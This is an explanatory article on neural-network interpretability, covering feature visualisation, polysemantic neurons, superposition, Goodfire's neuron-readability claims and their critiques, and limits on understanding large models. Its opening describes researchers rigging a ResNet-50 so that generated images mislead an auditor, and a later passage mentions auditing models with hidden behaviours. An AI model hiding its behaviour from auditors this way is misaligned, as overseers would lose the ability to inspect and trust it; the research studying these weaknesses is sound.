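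Researchers made the generated images for a ResNet-50 misleading without using a classifier. Generated images usually activate neurons much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units with biases so negative that only generated images could activate them. The pictures for all 512 neurons in one layer then came out nearly identical. The network's accuracy did not change, because photographs never activated the added units.

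A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor who relies on generated images. There is no reason to expect them in an ordinary network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those produced by photographs. If a generated image of a cat reliably shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same neurons as a photograph of one.

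The similarity scale runs from 0, for two photographs from different classes, to 1, for two photographs from the same class. The generated images scored roughly 0 for the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that a generated cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as an aeroplane or a pizza was. The score rose in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a cat drawn in unusual colours is still a drawing of a cat. But the mismatch continued into layers that detect parts of objects, so these images are poor evidence of how the network processes photographs on the way to its answer.

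### What the most activating image cannot guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better pictures of the same kind would not remove the problem. Even if a method always found the images with the highest and lowest activations and reported both values, a viewer could not be sure of predicting a general neural network's activation for any other image better than by always guessing the midpoint. The viewer could not even be sure of telling whether the activation would be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

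Two functions can be highest and lowest at the same inputs and still differ greatly in between. For a single pixel x between 0 and 1, both x and x¹⁰⁰ are lowest at x = 0, where they equal 0, and highest at x = 1, where they equal 1. But at x = 0.9, x is 0.9 and x¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003.

The proof even covers weighted sums of two or more pixels, if each pixel can range from 0 to 1. The neurons 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both reach their minimum when the two pixels are 0 and their maximum when both are 1. But for the input (1, 0), the first neuron gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The earlier result, that the best image for a first-layer neuron is its filter, relies on a different limit on the image. If the total length of the image is fixed, as in the method of Erhan and colleagues, raising one pixel means lowering the other, and their ratio in the best image matches the ratio of the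 weights.

The theorem is a reason not to treat generated images as guaranteed to be reliable for deep networks, but it doesn't imply that they are usually useless. Participants who got 72% or 82% right had clearly learned something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence.

### A picture as a label

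"An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1" uses the images in roughly this way. It compares them to variable names in a computer program, which replace arbitrary numbers with something easier to remember, and it doesn't claim that an image captures everything a neuron does. A programmer who sees a variable called "total_price" can make a good first guess at what it holds, but still reads the code to find out whether it includes tax.

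This answers much of the criticism, as long as researchers check their labels. For example, the curve detectors also passed tests that didn't depend on generated images. For neurons that received only a few minutes of attention, a misleading picture could easily have led to a wrong label. Comparing the picture with photographs is a quick first check, and it would expose the false feather neuron, because its top photographs would show feathers while its generated image would show a doughnut. However, Geirhos and colleagues cite later work showing that someone can manipulate a neuron's top photographs too.

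### Generating images for newer networks

Methods designed for InceptionV1 often work badly on later networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image to make its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising the activation. If three positions in a map have activations of 5, 0 and 9, and the values in a reference photograph are 1, 4 and 2, it sorts both lists and moves 0 towards 1, 5 towards 2 and 9 towards 4. This prevents the image from filling up with copies of one pattern, because photographs rarely have high activations everywhere.

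For neurons inside the network, the program also weights each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron. Otherwise the picture for a beak detector might include grass, just because birds often stand on it.

Görgün and colleagues generated images for ImageNet classes and tested whether CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, could identify each image's class. The table gives the share of images it classified correctly. MACO is a 2023 refinement of the wave method.

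| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Waves (2017) | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% |
| Görgün and colleagues | 66.6% | 63.5% | 68.2% |

In a study, 58 participants also rated the new images higher and described them more accurately. The new images are much more recognisable, but they aren't necessarily faithful to the network. The program for a class copies the statistics of photographs from that class, so the image may include typical details that the network hardly uses. For the vision transformer, the generated images even scored higher than real photographs. For inner neurons, participants rated how well an image matched the neuron's top photographs, which is easier than predicting the neuron's response to new ones.

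*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) applies ordinary activation maximisation to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It treats each number in the transformer's internal vectors as a channel. If those numbers belong to the residual stream, they may be poor units to visualise, because rotating the stream would mix them without changing the network's behaviour.

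### Automated descriptions and experiments

A person can't study every neuron in a large network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their test on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and the test would only measure how readable the units are. So researchers have built programs that describe neurons in words.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches, each with a unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and asks it to explain what the unit detects. The same model then tries to predict activations from that explanation. One unit, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, had an activation of 5 for a patch of grass and 6 for a cloudy sky. The model writes its explanation from the captions without seeing the patches, so it can't discover a pattern the captions leave out, such as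 the spacing of a texture.

Checking descriptions of neurons against many images is expensive too. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a more efficient design that cut the estimated cost of such a study from $108,000 to $720. It compared five leading methods for describing vision neurons, and Linear Explanations did best by a clear margin.

Agents can also choose their own experiments. An agent might guess that a neuron detects feathers, test that guess on images of a feather pillow and a plucked chicken, and then revise it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) contrasts this approach with a system in which a language model receives a fixed set of experimental results and writes its description in a single pass. *LINE* (2026) also explains vision neurons over repeated rounds.

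*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the idea to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. An experimenter can usually show an animal only hundreds or thousands of images, so the program tests its descriptions on a "digital twin", a model trained to predict the real neurons' responses, which can screen millions of images. If the twin mispredicts a neuron's responses, the description can be wrong too. Researchers who study an artificial network avoid this problem because they can run the network itself as often as they like.

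## Does each neuron have one job?

An automated description usually names one thing that a neuron detects. But some neurons seem to detect several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. A well-known example is neuron 55 in one of InceptionV1's later layers, which responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A researcher who knows only that this neuron is active can't tell whether it is responding to a cat or a car.

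For years, most researchers thought that the two features had nothing in common. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* says that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". By contrast, according to *Curve Detectors*, the curve neurons in InceptionV1 have no meaningful second function, and their weak responses to edges and angles follow naturally from how they detect curves.

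### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with a circuit from InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. If cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, the two uses of these neurons will rarely interfere, and later layers could still distinguish cars from dogs.

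*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, and that superposition is only one possible cause of it. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and two neurons that compute (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the network has as many neurons as features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied the idea in very small networks. Each one squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter list h, then tries to rebuild the original:

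h = Wx

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the directions that the network gives to the features. Take three features and only two hidden numbers. The network can spread the directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is cos 120° = −0.5. So each active feature adds 1 to its own output and −0.5 to the other two. With b = 0, the results are:

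| Features | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because ReLU removes the interference of −0.5. If two are active, it recovers each at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel and it recovers none of them.

The hidden numbers are polysemantic. The first one equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃, so a value of −0.5 could mean either the second or the third feature is active. We can only tell which from the other hidden number, which will be 0.87 or −0.87.

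The network could instead store two features perfectly and always guess the average value of the third. Which arrangement is better depends on how often features are active. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others. The guess then has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). In the 120-degree arrangement, exactly two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p), at a cost of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and all three are active with probability p³, at a cost of 3. The expected error is therefore

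3p²(1 − p) · 0.5 + p³ · 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

| Probability that a feature is active | Error, two features stored | Error, three features at 120 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Superposition cuts the error by a factor of about 65 for features that are active 1% of the time, but increases it for features that are active more than a third of the time. Most things that a network could usefully detect, such as a fire engine or the name of a particular town, are absent from nearly every input, so superposition seems worthwhile.

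Larger networks also have much more room for features. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a size of about 0.03, so a network could represent far more than 1,000 features with only slight interference between any two.

The toy model shows that superposition can benefit a network, but not that large networks use it. The model also applies no nonlinear function directly to its hidden numbers, so they are more like the entries of a transformer's residual stream than like its neurons.

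### A V shape in place of cats and cars

Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 research, now thinks both of its famous examples were mistakes. In the October 2026 essay mentioned at the start, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he argues that researchers misread ordinary neurons because their tools were weak and InceptionV1 was badly designed.

According to the technology journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata's team re-examined the cat and car neuron. They generated new images with settings that kept the network's activations close to the paths that real photographs produce. They also looked for what lowers the neuron's activation most, as well as what raises it.

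They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. It responds to a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. The earlier pictures looked like cats partly because ImageNet contains so many animals. A program that generates an image for the neuron tends to add whiskers and fur, even if the outline alone is enough to activate it.

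This is a better description than "cats or cars" because it also covers the flames and the fireboat. However, a loose description can fit almost anything. The neuron also responds to cat legs, and two legs make a V, but so do scissors, open books and the gap between two buildings. A strong test would show the network plain drawings of Vs and circles at many angles, like the tests of the curve detectors.

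Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the brain. Some neurons in the visual cortex of primates respond more to faces than to other objects, but also respond somewhat to clocks and fruit. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) concluded that these neurons respond to visual features that faces often have, rather than to faces as a category.

Cammarata's team also re-examined the dog neurons that seemed to also encode cars, using automated agents to trace gradients and switch off connections. They report finding neurons that respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. Later layers then send the signal to separate dog and car circuits.

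For superposition to explain this circuit, some later neuron would have to recover the car from the particular combination of dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron does. He never saw another circuit of this kind, and as far as he knows, no one has published one. This is a gap in the evidence for superposition, although few people have looked for such circuits as closely as the InceptionV1 team did.

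### Does a better-designed network have cleaner neurons?

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements in network design. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If small networks relied on superposition, their neurons should mix more unrelated things. Instead, he found that their neurons represented broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds.

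These results fit poorly with the tests in the previous section, in which people could predict how neurons respond in newer vision models no better than in InceptionV1. 高 says that Cammarata's figure of over 99% also holds for the last layer of ConvNeXt, which those tests covered. One possible reason is that a neuron's label can be clear without telling people how the neuron responds to less extreme photographs.

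Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. He cut InceptionV1's fifth layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections bypass this layer, so all the information about the image that reaches later layers has to pass through those 10 neurons. All 10 were interpretable. One detected curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others detected circles.

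This is only limited evidence against superposition. In the toy model, superposition helps only if features are active less than a third of the time. Edges and curves are common in photographs, and with only 10 neurons, each neuron is probably active often, so the theory would also predict broad categories here. A harder test would use rare features, such as the many thousands of names that a language model represents.

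### How a neuron could acquire related jobs

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition for explaining why one neuron responds to several things. On this account, a neuron would develop new uses from its existing ones. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

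An image neuron might first respond to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step between them made sense.

A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so a story made up from a neuron after training is weak evidence. It is much better to watch the neuron during training and see whether each new use is close to an existing one. Cammarata did this with InceptionV1's original design, following the least readable neurons he could find, and says that their new uses were reasonable and close to existing ones.

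The explanation affects how researchers should study a network. If the network packs unrelated features together, researchers have to separate them first, usually with a second network such as a sparse autoencoder. If features share a neuron because they are related, researchers can start from the neurons. Either way, knowing that a neuron responds to rapeseed or broccoli isn't enough to tell which one activated it on a particular input.

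### What a neuron pole is

Cammarata's best-known number for language models is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. The word "pole" is important. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to g:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. So g works like a gate:

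| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

When a neuron's gate is open, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. The two signs are called the neuron's poles, and they can have different jobs.

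In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that:

- roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

Earlier figures were far lower. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

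Better models and tools may explain much of the change, but the studies also measured different things. When poles are scored separately, a neuron with one job at each pole counts as two successes, even though it has two jobs. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one job at each pole.

The answer also depends on how many weak activations a researcher counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. His tool listed "unrelated" jobs for this neuron too, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only earlier text. He warns against treating 90% as precise, and says he kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

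Such a percentage should also be compared with the result for an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If an auditor could find one main job for half the poles in an untrained network, 90% in a trained one would be much less impressive than if the auditor could find none.

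### Removing weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, was published in November. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so benefits if customers believe that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests are a good reason to look for outside checks, and several appeared within weeks.

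Tigges and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A shared expert also runs for every token.

The researchers first asked how many neurons matter at any one moment:

1. Run the model on some text.
2. In each layer, look at the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose for the current token.
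3. Keep the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. Leave the shared expert alone.
4. Measure how much the loss rises.

The loss rose by 2.9%. For a language model, the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

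A researcher who wants to explain one prediction can ignore most of the neurons with only a modest loss. That doesn't make 92.2% of the neurons useless, because a different set is strong for each token. Most of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

### Do the descriptions predict anything?

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

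They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. Another model used the descriptions in three tests.

In the detection test, the judge model read a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is easy because, for a Colorado neuron, it might only require telling a passage about Denver from a recipe. Comparing the Denver passage with one about Utah would be more informative. Gurnee and colleagues' phrase neurons, described earlier, also looked almost perfect until the researchers checked them on more text.

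The figure would also be less informative in ordinary use, because most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where it does and 95% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be ones where the neuron fired strongly.

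The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers switched a neuron off, which harmed the model, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the judge had guessed for each token from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For instance, if switching off the neuron added 10 units to the loss and the best possible replacement would remove 8, the guesses would remove about 5.8. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what neurons do when they fire strongly.

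In the last test, the model wrote new text from the descriptions, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most. But as Geirhos and colleagues showed for images, knowing how a neuron behaves at its extremes doesn't guarantee anything about how it behaves in between.

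### What neurons add to the model

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what polysemantic neurons contribute to the output, whereas most research on these neurons had focused on what makes them fire. Both are at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme, so the work is independent of Goodfire.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" to the residual stream, which shows what these otherwise unrelated subjects have in common. An earlier automated description, based only on when the neuron fires, did not mention the name.

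Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is stronger evidence against superposition in neurons than it may seem, because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If one neuron represented both cats and cars, its vector would contain some of both, and it would add some "car" whenever it responded to a cat. Other neurons would then have to cancel the "car" part. Vectors that mix unrelated concepts in this way seem to be rare.

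They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. So researchers may not need a new dictionary for every layer.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so no single neuron holds the fact, though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without using the same neuron for unrelated things. Different facts can use different combinations of the same neurons, and 100 neurons form 4,950 different pairs.

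### The same test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The new study fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

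In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, a family from Google, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that the model needed rose a lot:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
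| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one label per second, reading the labels of the neurons behind a single token would take almost four hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 79 hours for the largest. Even if every label were perfect, the full explanation would be too long to be much use without some way of summarising it.

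The sparsity of Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons we count. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched in their test. Including its neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

An expert's neurons also receive only the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sends mostly place names to one expert, a neuron there may look specialised just because it receives little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as the real router did. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

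Explaining one behaviour should take far fewer neurons than keeping all of a model's predictions intact. The post also credits November 2025 work by Transluce, a research organisation, which showed that a small circuit of neurons can be enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Cammarata's essay therefore made a broader claim about an approach that others had already begun to revive.

### Superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons

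Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers that use most of their capacity compress features through superposition in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons.

The residual stream needs more compression, because everything one layer passes to a later one has to fit into it. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 neurons, and all of them read from and write to a vector of only 768 numbers. If each neuron's output carried a separate feature, there would be 48 features for every dimension.

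Linsefors thinks that using superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise. If k features with random directions are active in a space of d dimensions, their combined interference with any other feature is typically about √(k/d). With 1,000 dimensions and 10 active features, that is 0.1, which a neuron could easily filter out. With 250 active features it is 0.5, half the size of a real signal. A network could use some of its neurons to correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worthwhile.

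The argument also has some experimental support. A method for dividing a model's weights into separate components found fewer working components in the MLP layers than neurons. If this is right, the layers have enough neurons that features don't need to share them. The method also comes from Goodfire, so this evidence is not independent of the company.

If Linsefors is right, the toy model describes a real problem, but researchers applied it to the wrong part of the network. That would also explain why neurons can seem to respond to fairly distinct things while the vectors that pass between layers remain hard to interpret.

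### Labels, predictions and explanations

Some of the disagreement is about what "readable" means. MIT Technology Review collected reactions to Cammarata's essay in October, before the technical paper came out, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the field's progress. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability.

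Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model people understand, and Cammarata's 90% refers to how many neuron poles have one main job, so both can be roughly right. The argument is clearer if we separate three claims: that people can label neurons, that the labels predict what neurons do, and that labelled neurons explain a model.

There is now fairly good evidence that people can label many neurons. Goodfire's figures may be too high, but work by Shone and Dunlap, from outside the company, supports the same conclusion. The exact percentage is still uncertain, and the researcher behind the 23-model study plans to test the 90% figure directly.

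There is less evidence that the labels predict the model's behaviour, especially on text where a prediction would be most valuable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing them on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A useful label should also help us predict what the model will do better than we could from the prompt alone. For example, knowing that the Colorado neuron is active adds little if the prompt asks about Colorado.

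Practical tests have given mixed results. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models and that reading the prompt would not reveal.

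The claim that labelled neurons explain a model has the least support, because a label doesn't show how later layers use the neuron. The two edge filters from the three-pixel example have clear labels, "dark to bright" and "bright to dark". A neuron that adds their outputs detects any edge, while one that subtracts them shows which side is brighter. The labels are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ. With hundreds of thousands of active neurons, most of the explanation is in how they combine.

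*Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution, that some people have taken them too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. MLP neurons are only one part of a transformer. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said that MLP layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expected researchers to need different tools for attention and the residual stream.

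## Could a network be too large or too strange for people to understand?

Better tools will help only if people can understand a large network at all, and there are several reasons to doubt that they can. A network may contain too much for people to take in, and the right explanation may be hard to find or to be sure of. A network might also use concepts that people don't have.

### Too many weights to read

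As mentioned earlier, a person reading one weight per second would need about 32,000 years for a model with a trillion weights.

Software has made this less of an obstacle. A million programs working in parallel, each as slow as that reader, would read the trillion weights in under 12 days. But a person still has to understand the programs' output. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, reading the labels behind a single token could take days, as the study of 23 models showed.

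People usually understand large things by looking for repetition and structure rather than by reading every part. AlexNet's first layer produces 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 activations. If each position had its own weights, the layer would need about 105 million weights, more than the whole network has. Because the layer uses the same 96 filters at every position, someone who understands those filters understands all 290,400 activations.

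*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) has a more extreme example, a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions. If every neuron connects to every other, the table of weights W has 25 million entries. But suppose W is the product of two thin tables, W = UVᵀ, where U and V have only six columns each. Ignoring noise, the activity x then changes at each step like this:

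next x = U(Vᵀx)

The part in brackets is just six numbers. Calling them z gives

next z = (VᵀU)z

and VᵀU is a 6 × 6 table. Its 36 entries are enough to predict how the activity of the whole network develops. Reading all the weights would take 289 days, and reading this table would take 36 seconds.

So a network isn't necessarily beyond understanding just because it has many weights. But the example works because the wiring is unusually simple, and training may not produce anything like it in a language model.

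### Too much knowledge to summarise

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that networks with broad abilities have such a short description. In their view, people meaningfully understand a system only if they can describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows comparable rules for Go. People have written many books of advice on the game, but however many rules a player learns, the rest still matter a lot.

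The code that trains a network is short, but the weights also contain information from the training data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and appear in red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network that knows them has to store them, and a full account of the network has to list them.

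How briefly a network can be explained depends partly on its task. The clock-face addition network had to learn 113 × 113 = 12,769 answers, and one rule produces them all. Suppose someone filled a table of the same size with random numbers from 0 to 112. Each answer would carry log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits of information, so the table would hold about 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes). Almost no table of this kind can be described in much less space than that. A network could memorise it, but a full explanation of its answers would almost certainly be about as long as the table itself.

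Recognising photographs is somewhere in between. According to research that Lillicrap and Kording cite, networks trained on ImageNet are hard to compress to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. That is 600 times smaller than AlexNet, and a person could read the numbers in 28 hours. But Lillicrap and Kording stress that people can't understand the compressed networks either. A description can be short without explaining how a network works. For example, "whatever this code produces from these photographs and this random seed" identifies a set of weights exactly, but doesn't explain how they distinguish a cat from a dog.

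The argument is strong against a complete, short explanation but much weaker against partial ones. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory by much, but anyone can learn how it works because the names are in alphabetical order. Similarly, researchers might explain how a network retrieves facts about balloons without listing the facts.

*Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman partly explained a convolutional network. They trained it to judge which objects in a scene are nearer, using one picture for each eye. To do this, the network has to work out which points in the two pictures show the same point on an object. The researchers traced the signs and strengths of the weights and found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress wrong matches, although the obvious method is to look for good ones. This explanation leaves out nearly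 everything in the weights, but it revealed something surprising about how the network works.

How far partial explanations can go depends on how much of the network they leave unexplained. Suppose 10,000 rules describe a network completely, and the second rule explains half as much as the first, the third explains a third as much as the first, and so on.

| Rules known | Share of behaviour explained |
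|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 9,070 | 99% |

The first ten rules are useful, but ruling out a rare, dangerous behaviour would require almost the whole list, because any of the last few hundred rules could describe it.

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified description can be useful, for instance to predict eye movements, but they don't think a compact one could do a complicated task itself. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because all its atoms are alike, while every cell in a brain may be different. Simon and colleagues, who expect a scientific theory of deep learning, also compare it to the physics of gases, but they want it to predict coarse statistics such as a network's overall performance. They write that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world, and of little use. The two views conflict less than they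 might seem to, since both groups look for compact laws in how networks learn rather than in what a particular network has learned.

### Questions that take too long to answer

In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording suggested that understanding a network trained on a complex task might be impossible, and that researchers could look for a proof of this. Mathematicians can prove how hard it is to answer a precise question about a network, though not anything about "understanding" in general.

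Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose answer is yes or no. One of their questions is called MinimumChangeRequired:

- **Given:** a network M, an input x and a whole number k.
- **Question:** is there an input y that differs from x in at most k places and for which M(y) ≠ M(x)?

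Someone whose loan application has failed might ask this, to find out how little would have to change for it to succeed.

For a single neuron, it is easy to find the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision. Suppose a neuron takes inputs of 0 or 1 and approves a loan if 4a + 2b + c − 3d − 2 is at least zero. An application with a = b = c = 1 and d = 0 scores 5. Changing *a* lowers the score by 4, changing *d* by 3, changing *b* by 2 and changing *c* by 1. Changing *a* alone leaves a score of 1, which is still a yes, but changing *d* as well brings it to −2, so two changes are needed. A program can find this number by sorting the inputs by how much changing each one lowers the score.

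This method fails with hidden layers because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Testing every combination would take too long. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten of 1,000 inputs to change, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need over eight million years.

Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. A proposed answer can be checked quickly, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But no method can always find an answer quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The table shows their results for this question and three others. The problems marked "hard" are at least as difficult to solve quickly as NP-complete ones.

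| Question | Single neuron | Decision tree | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes to the input change the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
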